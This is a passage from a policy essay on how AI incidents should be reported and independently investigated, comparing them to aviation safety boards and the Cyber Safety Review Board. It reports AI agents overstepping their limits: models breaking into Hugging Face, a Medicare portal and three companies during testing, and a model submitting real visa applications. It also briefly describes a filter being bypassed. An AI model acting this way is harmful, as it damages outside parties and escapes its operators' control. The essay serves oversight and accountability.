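California's law, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027 and allow only 72 hours. These laws define an incident in much the same way, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference here. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta,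 2026) concluded that none of the known cases of agents breaking out had clearly met the definition.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified the office of the breach, but it may not have had to. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that only harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply in the Hugging Face case. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

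The EU AI Act does not require an independent outside investigation of an incident, but the AI Office can investigate one itself. Fischer and Presta report that in this case the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Europe therefore has a public investigator with legal powers, but it is also the regulator, so it has the conflict of interest that Congress set out to remove in 1974.

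No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and companies have often been slow to report them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

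The federal government began developing a process for reporting AI incidents in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out a reporting process. A day later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing.

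The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so this definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than California's or the EU's does. The practices define near misses separately. They also say developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter and find the root cause. All of this would help an outside investigator, but the practices are voluntary and leave the investigation to the developer.

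### Proposals for independent investigation

Some of the proposals would create a permanent investigator, while others ask for a single inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed a permanent body in March 2024, more than two years before the breach. It wanted the law to require companies to report certain incidents, and it wanted channels for other organisations and the public to report incidents voluntarily. After a significant incident, an independent agency would look for the root cause and recommend safety measures. CSET took the idea from transport, where investigation boards supply the evidence for safety rules that others write.

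On September 8, 2026, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had called for a new federal investigative agency modeled on the NTSB. In a separate statement that LawAI published, Arnold said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and a better view of the models that companies use internally. The last request matters because the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had never released. At the state level, the Aspen Institute has drawn up a framework for handling AI incidents. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* compares the framework to aviation investigations.

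GovAI would change the reporting rules in seven ways:

1. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. The rules would cover models in training, in testing and in internal use.
3. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation.
4. It would become easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. The rules would specify which data developers must keep.
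6. Regulators would try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they did, and the whole industry would learn the lessons.

Without the requirement to keep data, an investigator could find that there is no record to subpoena, as the NTSB did in the Boeing door plug investigation. GovAI's brief calls for independent investigations but not for a new agency to carry them out, so an existing agency or an accredited private group might do the work.

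METR made a proposal in late July, before its researchers went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep track of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its researchers had six days at OpenAI, and the earlier training incidents were out of scope.

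METR mainly asks questions about the model, such as what drove it to misbehave and which part of its training encouraged this. Nguyen and colleagues think this is the wrong place to start. They see the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards, and argue that starting with the model's behaviour makes it easier for managers to present their own decisions as unforeseeable. An investigator like the NTSB could examine both the model's behaviour and the managers' decisions. After the Washington collision, the board established what the helicopter's crew did and then asked why the FAA had allowed the route.

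The coalition letters are more limited. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes one in which a coalition asked the administration to investigate the breach with the help of independent auditors and to use the findings in writing rules for advanced AI. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dozens of organisations asked Congress to investigate and to consider whether the testing of advanced AI needs independent oversight. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) also calls for Congress to investigate. Oversight of testing could be permanent, but it is a different job from investigating accidents.

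The table compares the proposals. A dash means that the published summary, letter or news report gives no detail.

| Proposal | Who investigates | Trigger | Powers or access | Result | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | New independent agency | Significant incident | – | Root cause and safety recommendations | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena | New federal agency like the NTSB | Serious incident | – | – | Yes |
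| GovAI | Independent investigators | Sufficiently serious incident or near miss | Data that developers must keep | Plans for repairs, lessons for the industry | Permanent duty, not necessarily a new body |
| METR | Independent researchers, with the company | Most serious incidents | Models, transcripts, staff, training data | Root cause and a check on planned repairs | Permanent practice |
| Letter to the administration | Administration, with outside auditors | Hugging Face breach | – | Findings to guide federal rules | No |
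| Letter to Congress | Congress | Hugging Face breach | – | Possible new safeguards | No |

Most of these proposals seek an investigator independent chiefly of the AI company, whereas the 1974 Act made the safety board independent of the regulator. The proposals' emphasis is understandable, since OpenAI set the terms on which METR and Redwood worked, and the United States has no federal AI regulator. If one is created, investigators on its staff could satisfy much of what GovAI and METR ask for. Arnold and Llerena use the NTSB as their model, which more clearly suggests an investigator separate from the regulator.

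### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers have put more effort into audits and technical standards than into investigation. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The auditors would be government-licensed private organisations. According to a supporter of the bill in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, they would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. If an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it.

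Two other proposals rely on auditors. Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent audits. A bipartisan bill from six House members would have the Commerce Department accredit security auditors and create a post to oversee AI security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for securing AI agents (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

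An audit can prevent an incident, but if a company's safeguards fail, an auditor who approved them has the same conflict of interest as the FAA.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to accident investigation. It would require developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and would also mandate incident reporting and the preservation of forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Those records would give evidence to an investigator in any part of the government.

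## Whether an AI investigator should be separate from the regulator

One argument for separating an AI investigator from the regulator is that an investigator on the regulator's staff has a reason to overlook the regulator's mistakes. The regulator may have approved an unsafe model, exempted a company from a rule or missed a warning. The same concern about investigators overlooking a regulator's mistakes persuaded Congress in 1974. Companies may also speak more freely to a body that can't fine them or withdraw their products.

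### What the investigator must be separate from today

The first argument depends on there being a regulator that makes decisions about AI, which the United States doesn't yet have. No federal agency had approved the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so none would have had to investigate its own approval.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats want new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws. If the Republicans are right, an investigator would already have some government failures to examine.

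For now, the investigator mainly needs distance from parties other than the regulator that have an interest in its findings. Developers come first, since they set the terms of outside access. Government customers also have an interest, because an agency that relies on a model could be harmed if the investigator finds that model unsafe. The official designing the federal incident reporting process works for one such customer, the Department of War. The White House sets AI policy and, since the October 2026 ruling on the NTSB, can probably dismiss the members of any similar board.

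The bill closest to the 1974 Act comes from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the same number of members as the NTSB and the same terms, Senate confirmation and party limit, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The board could subpoena witnesses, would not assign legal fault, and would work independently of regulation and enforcement. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise agencies for what they failed to do.

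The bill is narrower than the NTSB's charter because it covers only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so it isn't obvious that the July breach would qualify. The board would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department would receive the auditors' reports under the FRONTIER Act. The board's independence would depend partly on how "coordinate" was interpreted. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

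A bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) takes the opposite approach. It would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside an institute of the Commerce Department, and the secretary and the heads of other agencies would choose its members. Such a board might give good advice about risks, but it would be badly placed to investigate the officials who chose its members.

### One agency that investigates and orders repairs

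The main alternative to separation is a single agency that both regulates and investigates. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes such an agency for the most extreme risks. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody, and the developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model and the company's records, and order all relevant developers to make changes.

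Ortega illustrates this with an imaginary attack in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports the attack six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid. The agency starts looking for the cause twenty days after the report. It finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the filter meant to block harmful requests, and requires developers to test their models against similar tricks before release.

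The DC-10 cargo door case is the best argument for giving the investigator the power to issue orders, because an agency with that power could have acted on its own finding without having to persuade the FAA.

Having one agency investigate accidents and write rules doesn't guarantee speed, however. Ortega's precedents include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does both. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the agency didn't issue new fire safety rules until 1980. It did more after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. But an outside commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter also investigated that accident, and it concluded that the regulator itself needed fundamental change.

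Ortega's proposal could easily create a conflict of interest, which Ortega doesn't discuss. Developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible in their national security cases, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency that investigates incidents might also review the cases before release. In the imaginary attack, the developer had not considered deceptive emails in its case. If the agency had reviewed and accepted that case, its investigators would have to report that their own colleagues had also overlooked this risk.

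This design is fast mostly because of the 24-hour notice and the power to give orders, and the agency that receives the notice and gives the orders doesn't also have to establish the cause. The FAA can ground an aircraft while the NTSB is still examining the wreckage. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Congress could grant DHS that power and have a separate body investigate, including whether DHS gave the order too late.

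A drawback of separation is that the regulator may ignore the investigator, as the FAA's long delay over cockpit traffic alerts shows. Requiring the regulator to reply publicly reduces this risk but does not remove it. If AI incidents became so dangerous that even a short argument between two agencies could lead to many deaths, the case for one agency would be much stronger. Even then, someone else should investigate incidents involving that agency.

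### Whether companies would speak more freely

The evidence for the second argument is mixed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine industries. Its best example of candour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and others report hazards and mistakes, often their own. The FAA handed the system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA mostly can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

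The Federal Railroad Administration copied the idea, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, so a recipient with no power to punish is not enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete hard, guard information about their models, and have almost no unions of the kind that help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. But they do support the first argument for separation, because regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators themselves look bad.

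### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American attempt to copy the NTSB for computer systems. President Joe Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to review major cyberattacks. It belonged to DHS and sent its recommendations to the secretary through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks. It usually had about 20 members, drawn from government and industry, and could not compel anyone to cooperate.

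The board completed three reviews. The first two covered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the hacking group Lapsus$. The third, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and stolen tens of thousands of emails from senior US government accounts. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Greene (2025) recounts in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that Microsoft's chief executive then told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. Greene led the team that drafted the executive order and later served on the board, so he is not a neutral judge, but the report was blunt and the company responded to it in public.

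A board inside a department and without subpoena power could therefore hold a powerful company to account, at least when the company cooperated. The Microsoft review is a poor test of whether the board could have done the same to the government. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that reached many federal agencies, including DHS, the board's own department. According to ProPublica, the board never reviewed SolarWinds, for reasons that remain unclear. A full account would have embarrassed Microsoft and might have embarrassed DHS, but nobody has shown that either is why the board didn't produce one.

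The board's place in DHS caused clearer problems in its fourth review, which concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. Dmitri Alperovitch, a board member, said that some companies had refused to give CISA details because the board was part of the agency, according to Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025). Greene, who then worked at CISA, spent much of his time assuring companies that the agency would not pass on what they told it. He calls the failure to make the board visibly independent "perhaps the biggest mistake" in its design.

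Greene adds that companies were more willing to share embarrassing information with the FBI and the National Security Agency than with CISA. This counts against the argument that companies talk freely to a body that can't punish them, because the FBI can build a criminal case and CISA can't. The companies seem to have feared an unflattering public report at least as much as a penalty. A separate AI investigator would also publish reports, so it would need subpoena power as well as companies' goodwill. The episode also counts against having the same agency contain an incident and investigate it. Companies that expect a public inquiry may withhold information from the people trying to help them, even if the law requires them to report the basic facts.

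The Cyber Safety Review Board's members from industry brought knowledge, but also conflicts of interest. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that they served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. They still often had to withdraw from cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* warned that people might see the board as a way for members to compel access to their competitors.

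In January 2025, the new administration ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees in a memo that referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). The board's Salt Typhoon review stopped at an early stage. In Axios's *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a former member said that any successors would probably have to start from scratch. By September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members, although it had kept the executive order that created the board.

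DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law, but the secretary would still have appointed the members from outside government. A board like the NTSB would have been harder to stop. The president can dismiss the NTSB's members if the October ruling stands, but the agency has its own staff and budget, and only Congress can abolish it. When the White House dismissed Alvin Brown in 2025, the NTSB's investigators kept working on the Washington collision.

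### South Korea's Jeju Air inquiry

South Korea recently faced the conflict of interest that Congress addressed in 1974. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan airport with its landing gear up, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The embankment supported an antenna that guides aircraft to the runway, and DW reported that renovations in 2020 had reinforced the embankment's concrete. The investigators who had to ask why the embankment was there belonged to the transport ministry, which oversees airports.

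Current and former ministry officials took part in the board investigating South Korea's Muan Airport crash, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Wonyi*, and bereaved families complained that the ministry was investigating itself. Nine days after the crash, the minister removed the board's chairman and ministry staff from the inquiry (Asia Business Daily, *Investigation of Muan Airport Disaster 'Excluding Ministry of Land Officials'*). This did not restore trust, and in December 2025 parliament set up its own inquiry, partly to examine whether government agencies had hidden or played down findings (Free Malaysia Today, *South Korean parliament passes bill to launch probe*, 2025).

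The police also searched the investigation board's offices. They needed a warrant because the board normally shares internal documents only voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure*. A less obvious consequence of distrust in an investigator is that witnesses have good reason to tell it less in later investigations once criminal investigators start seizing its files.

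In August 2026, the police asked prosecutors to charge seven ministry officials. They alleged that the officials had said in two statements that the antenna's installation met the rules, knowing it did not, and had agreed on a shared account to avoid blame, according to the Seoul newspaper 서울신문's *무안공항 로컬라이저 규정 위반 알고도 ‘문제없다’…국토부 공무원 7명 송치* (2026). The allegations are unproven and concern the ministry's press releases, not the investigators' findings. When the police searched the board's offices, they had named no board official as a suspect. The case therefore supports the claim that a regulator under suspicion may mislead the public, but not that its investigators went along with it.

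By July 2026 the board answered to the prime minister instead of the transport ministry. *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수* (정, 2026) reports the appointment of its new chairman, a professor of aerospace engineering, who promised to speed up the Jeju Air inquiry and strengthen the board's independence. Because the prime minister is also above the transport minister, the board's move falls short of the total separation that the 1974 Act calls for. The move also came about a year and a half into the Jeju Air inquiry, where independence was needed most. A country that waits for a disaster before separating its AI investigator from the regulator could also end up making the change partway through the inquiry.

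### Evidence, secrecy, expertise and speed

Some of the difficulties in investigating AI have little to do with whether the investigator is separate from the regulator. Almost all the evidence of an AI incident may be on the developer's computers, and the developer may routinely delete it, whereas an air crash usually leaves wreckage, and flight recorders are built to survive.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators would need, including the instructions an agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, the responses of the tools it used, and a record of recent changes to the system. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers have nothing stored. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action,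 so even a complete log can mislead. Investigators may have to run the incident again on the same version of the model.

The best safeguard against losing evidence is a legal duty to preserve the logs and a copy of the model as soon as a company discovers an incident, backed by a subpoena and penalties for destroying evidence. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when agents handle money or other risky tasks. Separating the investigator from the regulator would not solve this problem, since an independent investigator would find the same records missing. The duty would have to be precise, because carmakers faced with unclear rules on which safety documents to hand over denied that defects existed or gave regulators confusing answers, as Wei and Heim recount. Outside monitoring would not replace the duty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that commercial technology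 already existed for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, but that this readiness depended on the deployer's cooperation.

Secrecy is harder to resolve. Logs can contain customers' private data, details that would help a competitor, or instructions for an attack that still works. Investigators could work on the company's premises or through restricted access to the model, as Ezell and colleagues propose, and publish the cause without the attack instructions. Federal law already lets the NTSB publish a trade secret only when health or safety requires it, usually after hearing the company's objections. Companies also bring in lawyers as soon as they discover a breach, and if they show documents to an investigator, they may lose the right to keep those documents out of court. Congress could pass a law preserving that right.

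Separating the investigator from the regulator matters more for decisions about secrecy than for access to logs, because someone has to decide what to withhold. OpenAI had that power over the report by METR and Redwood's researchers. If a government department that uses the model had it, the department could cite national security to hide its own mistakes. An independent board would still have to follow classification rules, but it could tell Congress when it thought an agency was abusing them.

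Few people understand the most advanced models, and most of them work at the companies that build them, used to work there or hope to. Separating the investigator from the regulator doesn't change that, and it may make the shortage worse, because two agencies would compete for the same specialists. The shortage is a better argument for a combined agency than speed is. Alperovitch wants a new cyber board to have full-time members, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which would at least stop them from working for a competitor at the same time. Greene would let the board add temporary voting members with the right expertise. It would be safer to follow the NTSB's party system and give company engineers no vote. Either way, the investigator needs money to pay people well and rules on what they may do when they leave.

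Aviation has few crashes, but AI may produce more small incidents than any board could investigate. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. The NTSB doesn't try to investigate every road accident, and an AI board could likewise take the worst cases and a sample of the revealing ones, while another body collected the rest and looked for patterns. Greene, drawing on the cyber board's experience, advises reviewing specific incidents instead of broad topics, and only when the board can learn something that others can't.

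Separation might matter most in choosing cases. An investigator who has to leave out most incidents can leave out an embarrassing one without lying, and the SolarWinds review that never happened shows how hard it is to find out later why a case was left out. An AI board should therefore choose its own cases, except for a short list of incidents that it must investigate, and should have to explain publicly when it declines a case.

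The NTSB took almost a year to investigate the Washington collision, which was quick for such a complicated case. In that time, an AI developer may replace its model twice. An investigation can also start too early. Greene argues that a board should wait until a cyberattack is over because its questions distract the people trying to stop the attack, though such attacks often have no clear end.

Investigators could partly address the delay by publishing in stages, as the NTSB did with its urgent recommendations after the collision. A regulator with emergency powers could act on the early findings while the investigation continued. A slow final report would still be useful, because a company may carry its habits over to the next model. For example, it would help to know why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the first alarm, even if nobody ever ran those models again.
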